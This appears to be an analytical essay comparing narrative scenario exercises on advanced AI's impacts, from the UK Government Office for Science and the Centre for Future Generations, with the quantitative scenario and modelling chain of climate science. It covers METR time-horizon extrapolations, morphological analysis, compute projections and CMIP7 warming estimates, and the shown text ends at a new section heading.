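# Quantitative scenario modelling of advanced AI's impacts, compared with the methods of climate science

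## What scenarios, forecasts and models can say about the future

Quantitative scenario modelling describes a possible future in numbers by running a set of assumptions through equations. Climate scientists have worked this way for decades. They make assumptions about how population, industry and energy use will change, then use linked models to estimate the resulting emissions, temperatures and, less reliably, damage. People who study advanced AI, meaning systems that match or beat skilled humans across a wide range of mental work, have mostly described possible futures in prose. Governments use these accounts to plan, but they seldom show how large an effect would be, or how far it would shrink if one assumption changed. Since 2025 economists have modelled AI's effects on growth, wages and jobs in some detail, but there has been far less modelling of its effects on politics, security and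 the rest of social life.

Publishing a scenario, a forecast or a projection commits a researcher to quite different things, though the terms sound similar in everyday speech. The question of how much human office work AI will be able to do by 2030 illustrates the differences.

### Scenario, forecast, projection

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, written without claiming that it will happen. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains one called Transformation Economy. From 2029 onwards, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. Firms adopt it fast, a large share of people in cognitive jobs lose their work by 2030, and most of the profits go overseas. The office attached no probability to any of this. It wanted departments to test how a policy, such as a retraining scheme, would fare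 in such a world. The scenario has to be consistent and worth worrying about to serve that purpose, but it will not have been wrong if most office workers still have their jobs in 2030.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. The average economist gave a 61% probability that AI progress by 2030 would follow a "moderate" or "rapid" course, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. "Rapid" means that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. This forecast is about the actual 2030, so people can compare it with what happens. One outcome cannot refute a 61% probability, but anyone can score a forecaster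 who gives many probabilities, because about 61 in 100 of the events to which a good forecaster gives 61% should happen.

A projection is a model's result under stated assumptions. The best-known AI example starts from measurements by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which gives AI systems software tasks and times skilled humans on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, extends the trend in these horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, AI systems could carry out week-long pieces of a project by the late 2020s. If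 the faster pace of recent systems persists, they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027. Both projections can be correct, because each describes only what would follow from its assumed pace.

People can easily drop the "if" when they repeat a projection. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, distinguishes projections from predictions by this dependence on assumptions (*Annex II*, 2022). An older page from the IPCC's data centre, *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, adds that a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

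Some statements fall between forecasts and projections. Karger and colleagues also asked economists to assume rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59% in 2030. Their answer is conditional, like a projection, but it rests on their judgment, so nobody else can rerun it with a different retirement age or slower adoption to see what changes. Others can do this with a model, which is the main reason to build one.

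### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

Models are subject to parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into them, and structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether they have the right equations and causes. METR's trend illustrates both on a small scale.

The simplest model of the trend is an exponential,

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d},$$

where $H_0$ is the time horizon at the start, $t$ is the number of days that have passed and $d$ is the doubling time. METR's figure for February 2026, which the Government Office for Science quotes, was about 12 hours. For the doubling time there are two candidates, both METR's and both quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026): 196 days over the whole period 2019–2025, and 131 days since 2023. Four years, or 1,461 days, takes the model to February 2030.

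| Equation | Number that goes in | Time horizon in February 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doubling every 196 days | About 2,100 hours |
| Exponential | Doubling every 131 days | About 27,000 hours |
| S-curve | Bend in June 2025 | Under 5 hours |

The first two rows differ only because of parameter uncertainty. At 2,000 working hours a year, the tasks would take a person about a year at the slower pace and nearly fourteen years at the faster one. A 65-day difference in doubling time therefore produces a thirteenfold difference in task length. The 131-day doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and across that interval alone the 2030 figure ranges from roughly 6,500 to 155,000 hours.

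The third row uses a different equation. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, which climbs steeply, bends at an inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling, to METR's results for fifteen leading systems up to November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling had to be below five hours. An exponential has no ceiling, so no choice of doubling time could produce this result.

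METR's 12-hour reading, from the same month as the paper, contradicted this S-curve even though the curve had fitted the past much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential, though the two fits minimise different kinds of error and the comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile the exponential one was. METR objects to such fits because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That seems right, and it means the data could not establish a ceiling at five hours but also cannot rule out one at five hundred.

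Modellers routinely handle uncertainty about parameters by running a model many times with different inputs and reporting the spread of results, and uncertainty about structure by running several models side by side. Both methods assume some agreement about which inputs and models to include. Uncertainty is called deep when people cannot agree on the probabilities, the right model or even the list of possible outcomes. The IPCC glossary's definition also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes.

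The Government Office for Science says that it writes scenarios because of deep uncertainty, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve it. This is a slight overstatement as a general rule, since one more measurement was enough to rule out the five-hour ceiling. But no measurement available in 2026 could show whether voters in 2030 will accept AI in hospitals, and any estimate of that probability would depend mostly on who was asked.

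### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Many people who disagree about AI's future are talking about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when people have worked that ability into widely used products and routines. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

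The gaps between the stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a user count is weak evidence of how much firms have reorganized their work around a tool. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher could be right to predict artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist also right to predict no major effect on jobs until 2045.

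Numbers are easiest to find for capability, partly because its main input, compute, can be counted. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It depends on purchased chips and electricity, and the compute behind leading systems has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Capability itself is also fairly easy to measure, because a laboratory can give a new system the same 228 tasks as the last one, score most of the results automatically and have an answer in weeks. Sarma and colleagues accordingly rate the trend in compute as a signal of high robustness, and forecasts of economic impact as signals of low robustness.

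Even the capability figures are less certain than they look on a chart. Some writers have compared METR's graph of AI time horizons to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) accept that the graph has played a similar public role, but note that a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a physical quantity like carbon dioxide. When they reanalysed the data, they found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The data are weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. It regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable, and its chart stops in May 2026.

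Modelling the stages after capability requires data beyond capability measurements. METR explains why an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job. The human timings resemble those of a new hire with no background in the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. To estimate how many jobs will be lost, a modeller would also need to know which firms adopt the system, how much they let it do unsupervised, and where the people it replaces find work, none of which a test suite measures.

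Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid AI progress. Their forecasts of labour force participation in 2030 still ranged from 54.7% at the 10th percentile to 62.3% at the 90th, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The top of that range is almost exactly the 2025 rate, while the bottom would mean a fall of about eight percentage points within five years. The researchers found that beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy accounted for more of the experts' disagreement than beliefs about how fast AI will improve, so even a perfect forecast of capability would leave the larger part of that disagreement unresolved.

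### Effects that spread

Labour force participation is easier to model because it is one quantity in one system. Cascading effects are harder, since a change in one system causes changes in others, which may feed back on the first. The IPCC uses a related term for extreme weather, where a flood or storm sets off further disruptions whose total far exceeds the original damage.

Suppose firms replace many of their office staff with AI. A government that relies on wage taxes then collects less money, so it cuts spending on clinics and schools, and waiting lists lengthen. Angry voters elect a party that promised to restrict AI, and firms automate more slowly than first supposed.

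Each link in this chain belongs to a different discipline: labour economics, public finance, the study of public services, and political science. The early links have natural units, such as jobs and pounds, but there is no agreed unit for political anger, and no equation relating waiting lists to votes that holds across countries. Errors also multiply. If each of four links might be half or double its best estimate, the final figure could be anywhere from a sixteenth to sixteen times the central estimate, in the extreme case where every error points the same way. Because the last link also affects the first, a modeller has to simulate all the links together over time rather than work through them once in order, so a mistake in the politics also distorts the figures for automation.

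Climate science has a chain of models linking human activity to harm. An equivalent for AI would have to link compute to capability, capability to use, use to jobs and incomes, and those to politics and security. Sarma and colleagues find that no model with validated parameters currently covers the whole path from capability to societal transformation. Forecasts can also affect the start of the AI chain, because an optimistic forecast attracts money and talent and may bring the predicted systems closer, whereas predictions about carbon dioxide don't change how much heat it traps. Each attempt to quantify AI's effects can be judged by how far along this chain it gets and at which link it fails.

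## Two narrative exercises on AI, from the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations

The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, have each published five scenarios that describe, almost entirely in words, how AI's capabilities could affect jobs, elections and war. Both teams used morphological analysis, which builds scenarios by listing every combination of a few key factors and discarding the inconsistent ones. People who start from a ready-made story tend to miss futures that none of them finds natural. A full list of combinations includes those futures, so the team has to give a reason for dropping them.

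The list grows quickly, because $n$ factors with two possible outcomes each give $2^n$ combinations. Teams can shorten the work by judging whether pairs of outcomes from different factors can occur together. If two outcomes cannot, they can drop every combination that contains both, which is a quarter of the total. Nine factors give 512 combinations but only 144 such pairs.

### From 32 combinations to five British scenarios

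The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first did this in 2023, working quickly for the AI Safety Summit that November. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), more than 70 experts contributed. The team listed 27 uncertainties, from compute shortages to public sentiment, and grouped them under five headings: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; how widely people use AI; and geopolitics. For each heading, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was AI that only responds to requests, under human oversight, and the high outcome was an early artificial general intelligence that improves itself and can set its own goals. GO-Science called this split "unrealistically binary" and used it only to narrow down the possibilities.

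Two outcomes under each of five headings make 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. They did not vote on probability, and the team deliberately left out futures that were mostly benign. So if a department's plan works in four of the five scenarios, that does not mean it has an 80% chance of working.

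In its June 2026 update, GO-Science treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of them. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a score of 1 for capability means systems well ahead of those of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
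|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, too many for a workshop to discuss, so GO-Science revised its old set of scenarios instead. Four of the scenarios are based on earlier ones, and GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

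A modeller would enter a rate of adoption and calculate the resulting job losses. GO-Science instead adjusted its scores to fit scenarios it had already written. It raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because job losses on the scale described would require many firms to use AI, and it lowered safety in Take-Off from 4 to 1 to fit the scenario's themes. Slow Burn's score for distribution and access is 3 in its own chapter but 2 in the annex on changes, a discrepancy that would alter a model's results but doesn't affect the story.

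Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and in both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, most firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate whole roles, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Capability alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs, which fits what Karger and colleagues found when they asked experts why they disagreed. But the two scenarios also differ on all five other scores, so readers can't tell whether market concentration, the pace of adoption or international cooperation made the difference. With a model, researchers could change one factor at a time.

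### Nine yes-or-no questions

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG's) five stories year by year. CFG explains separately how it developed them. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, often with a numerical threshold.

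| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably carries out well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on the scale of, say, a million deaths |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
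| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than $10^{27}$ calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win the AI race |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on the most powerful models |

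CFG dropped job loss as a factor because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and dropped the speed of uptake for similar reasons. This avoids double counting but leaves no factor for AI's effects on ordinary people's lives, which are added only when someone writes the story. GO-Science treats jobs as a separate uncertainty, but acknowledges that its six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on social effects such as loneliness or inequality.

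Nine yes-or-no factors give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. CFG discarded combinations for being inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, though only inconsistency is a matter of logic.

CFG removed the 64 of its 512 combinations that pair a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead and no multilateral agreement. This exclusion is logically sound only if the front-runner is American. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of everyone, including the best Chinese developer, so the American lead could not be narrow, which CFG defines as less than a year. If the front-runner were Chinese, the best American developer would be at least a year behind, which literally satisfies "less than a year ahead". The exclusion therefore also removes a Chinese front-runner without any argument, and European governments might well want to think about that future. CFG's explanation also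 reverses its own definition by describing the narrow American lead as one of at least a year. On that wording, an American front-runner would meet both conditions, and there would be no reason to exclude anything.

CFG also dropped combinations in which nobody has automated AI research and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It reasoned that misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. Taken literally, this rules out the world as it was in April 2025, when CFG finished its work, along with most futures in which progress stalls. CFG presumably meant that alignment stops mattering in such worlds. In that case, it should have merged the combinations that differ only on alignment instead of deleting half of them.

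Together, the four exclusions that CFG published leave 210 of the 512 combinations, so most of the remaining work was grouping by judgment. The team sorted these into about ten storylines, partly because it thought readers could not cope with more, and then revised them with 20 outside experts. The arms race scenario, for example, originally ended in acute conflict. Reviewers thought a long standoff between rival blocs was also possible, so the published version has both endings.

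The final set has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, they differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control its development. Özcan and colleagues admit that these two dimensions "are not precisely defined". The 512 combinations probably helped the team notice futures it would otherwise have overlooked, but they did not determine which five scenarios it chose.

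### No probabilities, and no British policy

Like GO-Science, CFG assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It considered doing so but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think through each path and the decisions leading to it.

Assigning probabilities to GO-Science's five scenarios is also technically difficult. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of every scenario, and perhaps to move from one to another, so the five are not mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities add up to 100%. People can sensibly estimate the chance that British unemployment will exceed 8% in 2030, but they cannot do the same for Transformation Economy until someone specifies how much of the story has to come true. Every extra detail also makes a story less likely to come true in full, although the details make it useful to planners. Some groups do offer probabilities. For instance,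 appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* has three projections that differ in the speed of progress, and a chapter partly about their probabilities.

The British scenarios also leave out any new policy from the British government ("policy off", in GO-Science's term). This lets officials use the scenarios to test new policies, though GO-Science calls it implausible that ministers would do nothing before 2030.

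Leaving out new UK policy makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast would be. It also makes them lopsided, because foreign governments do act. In Take-Off, the US government draws the leading American companies into a public-private partnership and decides who gets the best systems, while the UK government does not respond. In Transformation Economy, income tax receipts fall and welfare spending rises, but the government leaves tax rates unchanged. The scenarios are best read as descriptions of what might happen if Britain introduced no new policies.

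### Numbers added after the stories

The Centre for Future Generations had studied the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the climate narratives that come with matching figures for population and income. After writing its own stories, it added yearly figures for two quantities to help readers compare the scenarios. It calls these figures "quantitative descriptions", which is accurate because they illustrate stories that were already written.

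One of the two is the compute used in the largest training run completed each year. CFG started from an estimate for xAI's Grok 3 model of $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It then gave each scenario a growth factor and a slowdown factor. In Plateau, the slowest scenario, compute at first grows 2.5-fold a year and the slowdown factor is 0.7. In Take-off, the fastest, the figures are 3.5 and 0.9. AI 2027, another scenario exercise, assumed growth of 3.4-fold a year for the leading company.

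The largest run of 2030 is the starting figure multiplied by six yearly growth factors:

$$C_{2030} = C_{2024} \times g_{2025} \times g_{2026} \times \dots \times g_{2030}$$

CFG describes the slowdown as a decrease in the growth rate over the years, which can be calculated in at least two ways. One is to multiply the whole growth factor by 0.7 each year, which for Plateau gives 2.5, 1.75, 1.23, 0.86, 0.60 and 0.42. From 2028 the factor is below one, so each year's largest run is smaller than the last. The other is to multiply only the percentage increase by 0.7. Growth of 150% in the first year then becomes 105% in the second and about 74% in the third, so the factors are 2.5, 2.05, 1.74, 1.51, 1.36 and 1.25, and compute never falls.

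| What the slowdown factor shrinks | Plateau in 2030 | Take-off in 2030 | Take-off as a multiple of Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole growth factor | $5.3 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ | About 330 |
| Only the yearly increase | $1.1 \times 10^{28}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{29}$ | About 28 |

The choice hardly matters for Take-off, but it changes the Plateau figure twentyfold. CFG advises readers to rely on comparisons between scenarios rather than on any single number, but the ambiguity affects those comparisons most. It is not clear which calculation is right. CFG writes of growth slowing, which suggests that it continues, but in one ending of Plateau companies stop training new large models in 2028, which fits a decline. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a later scenario, avoids the problem by stating the growth factors. It projects that growth in the world's total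 supply of AI compute, historically 3.4-fold a year, will slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

The Plateau figures also fit poorly with the Plateau story. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI launches a training run with five times more compute than any previous public model, but by either calculation the largest run grows less than twofold that year. CFG lists the events for which it departed from its formula, and this launch is not among them.

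In Take-off, CFG's most explosive scenario, both calculations exceed $10^{29}$ operations, which CFG cites as the research group Epoch AI's estimate of what would be feasible by 2030 for a model trained from scratch. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extends current trends, projects training runs 1,000 times the size of the largest in 2025. Take-off reaches only about 380 or 640 times the 2024 level, so it assumes less compute than a simple continuation of the trend.

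For its other quantity, the automation of AI research, CFG used a METR test of seven machine-learning research tasks, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues present in *RE-Bench*. A score of 0 is no better than the starting solution, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. CFG took 0.75, the best result of 2024, as its baseline. It then generally added 0.05 to 0.1 a year in slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in fast ones. Take-off, CFG's fastest scenario, rises by 0.46 in one year to 1.21 in 2025, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus.

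There does not appear to be a published 2026 score for all seven of the benchmark's tasks, so it is unclear which of CFG's curves came closest. Results for newer models in early 2025 covered only some of the tasks, and one of the stronger results seemed to depend heavily on a single task. CFG also expected the benchmark to stop being informative at a score of about 1.7. Newer results on METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, cannot be used instead, because CFG made no projections of it.

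Even with perfect figures, these scenarios would not model AI's effects. Doubling the growth factor in Plateau would not change the cyberattacks or job losses in the story, because no equation connects them to it.

### Why both teams stayed with words

Both teams give deep uncertainty as their first reason. The Centre for Future Generations notes that scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve with more compute and data, are observations rather than laws of nature, so progress could stall if any input runs short. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree on whether progress will speed up or level off as AI takes over more of AI research. New data may not settle this, because the experts start from different assumptions about how that research works. An average of their forecasts would describe a future that hardly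 any of them expects. Their disagreement is a good reason not to give a single probability, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, since a modeller can write a separate set of equations for each view and compare the results.

Breadth seems to be the stronger argument for narrative scenarios. In Decentralised Mayhem, one of Plateau's two endings, FrontierAI's large training run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. By December 2027 researchers have broken its safeguards, and uncensored copies spread. Ransomware hits retailers and town councils, disinformation grows, and people turn against the whole AI industry, including the companies that kept their models closed. Governments hastily ban the open release of large models. Small firms then have to buy protection from AI companies, whose own open releases helped create the danger. Özcan and colleagues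 cover security, public trust, law and market power in about two pages, and it is easy to see how each step leads to the next. However, readers can't tell how large any of these effects are. The story puts the collateral damage from one server shutdown at "billions" and gives no total for the attacks.

The speed of change in AI is a less convincing reason to use narratives instead of quantitative models. CFG worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and says that even a month or two can substantially change the outlook for AI. It had to revise its stories after Donald Trump's re-election and the release of strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. GO-Science rewrote all of its narratives for 2026, with new evidence, workshops and peer review. A modeller can replace an outdated growth rate in an afternoon. Narratives have the advantage only when a model's equations are out of date, which does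 happen in this field.

Officials also have to read and use the result. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, took three of GO-Science's scenarios and treated advanced AI as a given. It then asked what each scenario would mean for patients, staff and the health service's dependence on suppliers, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. A table of forty parameters seems unlikely to have led to the same conversations.

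CFG and GO-Science are also wary of false precision. CFG calls its benchmark scores "demonstrative only", and GO-Science prefers to give the direction of change rather than point estimates. The compute figures justify this caution, since $5.3 \times 10^{26}$ looks exact but becomes twenty times larger under a different reading of one sentence. GO-Science does not treat this as a reason to avoid models altogether, and says that other parts of government are modelling automation's effect on productivity and growth.

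### Checking and comparing stories

The obvious complaint about such scenarios is that nobody can check them. They have no probabilities to score, and if the future is expected to contain elements of all five, almost any outcome will seem to confirm the set.

This is only partly fair, because CFG put dates in its stories. In Plateau, money for huge data centres is becoming scarce by 2026, and capabilities have levelled off by the end of that year. Neither has happened. GO-Science reported in June 2026 that AI investment had expanded significantly and that AI already surpassed experts in certain domains. Plateau was not a forecast, but the mismatch gives readers a reason to set aside that version of a slowdown and look for one that starts later, such as GO-Science's Slow Burn, where it starts in 2028. Dated details make it easier to rule out scenarios, even without probabilities.

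Comparing sets of scenarios from different teams is harder. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), offers four scenarios as a baseline for analysing AI's possible effects. In these, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper assigns no probabilities either, though it uses past trends to make the scenarios more concrete. Its scenarios are fairly easy to match with GO-Science's, because both teams describe AI partly by the length of the tasks it can do. In the OECD scenario where progress continues, AI can complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month. In GO-Science's middle trajectory, it can complete tasks of a month or longer, so the two describe much the same AI.

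The stories rarely describe AI's effects on society in a common unit. GO-Science says the economy in Augmented Growth could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, which readers can compare with a forecast. But it puts unemployment in Transformation Economy at "recession-era levels". British unemployment peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 12% in 1984, a difference of more than a million people in a workforce of roughly 35 million. CFG defined a threshold for job loss, a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment because of AI, but this was one of the factors it dropped.

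## How climate scientists turn scenarios into numbers

Climate scientists also begin with stories, but they give each story figures for population, income and policy, then run those figures through a series of models. Their newest scenarios belong to the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7). In a model intercomparison, several independent teams run the same inputs, so differences in the results come mostly from the models. CMIP, an initiative of the World Climate Research Programme, organises this for dozens of climate modelling centres, and its ScenarioMIP group designs the scenarios they all run. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios, ranging from High, in which governments roll back climate policy, to Very Low, in which emissions fall about as fast as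 the designers find plausible.

### From a story to a temperature

In the Medium scenario, governments keep the climate policies they had put into effect by 2025 and add no new ones. It excludes pledges that no policy supports. This resembles GO-Science's "policy off" rule, but it covers climate policy in every country, so it avoids the lopsidedness of the British scenarios.

Modellers then need figures for population and income, which they take from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The SSPs' five narratives are sustainability (SSP1), a middle road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). The Medium scenario uses SSP2, in which world population peaks at about 10.1 billion around 2080 and falls to 9.9 billion by 2100 (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The 2100 figure is a billion higher than in the 2013 version of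 SSP2. Researchers updated the figures in 2024 without having to write a new narrative.

Teams use integrated assessment models to calculate each scenario's energy use and emissions. These models link a model of the economy to modules for energy, land use and a simplified climate. The ones used for the IPCC's emission scenarios typically calculate the cheapest way to meet a given policy or climate target, often by applying a carbon price. ScenarioMIP asked for more than one version of each scenario and then picked one as the "marker" for climate modellers to use. The marker for the Medium scenario comes from IMAGE, a Dutch model, and in it the world still emits 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100. Six other models supplied the markers for the other six scenarios.

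The teams hand over a fairly short list of quantities: emissions of carbon dioxide, other greenhouse gases and air pollutants, and changes in land use. These figures are adjusted to join up with the historical record in 2023, and climate modelling centres then feed them into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and living things. The models first calculate how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much the land and oceans absorb. In earlier rounds, every centre received the same concentrations, which hid the uncertainty in this step. Most centres will now calculate carbon dioxide concentrations themselves, but they still receive the concentrations of methane and nitrous oxide.

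Higher greenhouse gas concentrations produce radiative forcing, a change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off, measured in watts per square metre. The climate model uses this to calculate warming, rainfall and other features of the climate. Specialists in floods, harvests or disease then add local detail, correct for known biases and combine the results with figures for population and land use. Some economists skip the local detail and use a damage function, which converts warming directly into lost income.

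The chain runs in only one direction. ScenarioMIP told the teams to leave out any effect of climate change on farming, energy use or economic growth, because impact researchers would otherwise count the same damage twice and because the integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage. The economy in the High scenario is therefore unaffected by more than three degrees of warming, and Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they can call High plausible only on this assumption. Climate scientists have mostly set feedback aside here, which allows each discipline to work separately. Feedback also makes AI's effects hard to model, for instance when angry voters slow down automation.

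The process is slow. In the previous round, modellers began the economic runs in 2015 and finished the climate runs in 2020. By then, several of the years they were projecting had already passed.

### From tonnes to degrees

Earth system models need so much computing time that centres can run only a handful of scenarios. Researchers get quicker answers from emulators, which are simplified climate models calibrated to behave like the full ones. Hausfather ran the new scenarios through 841 versions of an emulator called FaIR. Each version has different settings, and together they match past warming, ocean heat and the IPCC's assessment of how sensitive the climate is. This produces a median and a range for each scenario before the full models have finished.

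Emulators are still weak at simulating daily weather, several variables at once, and futures in which temperatures peak and then fall, because few full simulations of such futures exist to train them on. ScenarioMIP therefore calls for all seven scenarios to be run on the full models too.

For global temperature there is an even simpler method. The IPCC has found that warming rises almost in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted, largely regardless of when they emitted it. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne, and the two effects roughly cancel. So

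$$\Delta T \approx k \times E,$$

where $E$ is the additional carbon dioxide in thousands of billions of tonnes, $\Delta T$ is the additional warming and $k$ is the warming per thousand billion tonnes.

Hausfather's figures give a value for $k$. From 2024 to 2100, the world emits 3,820 billion tonnes in High and 310 billion in Very Low, a difference of 3,510 billion. Median warming in 2100 differs by 1.7°C, so $k$ is 1.7 ÷ 3.51, or about 0.48°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 0.45°C for carbon dioxide alone. Hausfather's figures probably give a slightly higher value because the scenarios also differ in methane and other pollutants.

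That calculation did not use the Medium-to-Low scenario, so the scenario can serve as a test. Its emissions total 1,757 billion tonnes, 1,447 billion more than Very Low. At 0.48°C per trillion tonnes, the difference adds 0.7°C of warming, for a total of 2.3°C, the same as FaIR's median.

| Scenario | Narrative | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, straight line | Warming in 2100, FaIR median | FaIR 5–95% range |
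|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low | SSP1 | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | 384 | 1.6°C | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.5°C |
| Low | SSP2 | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | 2,566 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| Medium | SSP2 | 2,814 | 2.8°C | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High | SSP3 | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

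The line is never off by more than about 0.1°C, although the seven scenarios come from seven different models and describe very different societies. It is less accurate outside this range. For the 7,600 billion tonnes in the highest scenario of the previous round, it gives 5.1°C, compared with FaIR's 4.7°C.

The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on the climate itself. For the Medium scenario alone, the range spans 1.7°C, as much as the gap between the medians of the highest and lowest scenarios.

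The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for such ranges. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range of 3.2–5.4°C by the end of the century for its highest scenario, and its 2021 report gave a "very likely" range of 3.3–5.7°C for the successor scenario (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*). The ranges are about equally wide, but the second expresses much more confidence. Both depend on the emissions in the scenario, and neither indicates how likely those emissions are.

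### How old projections fared

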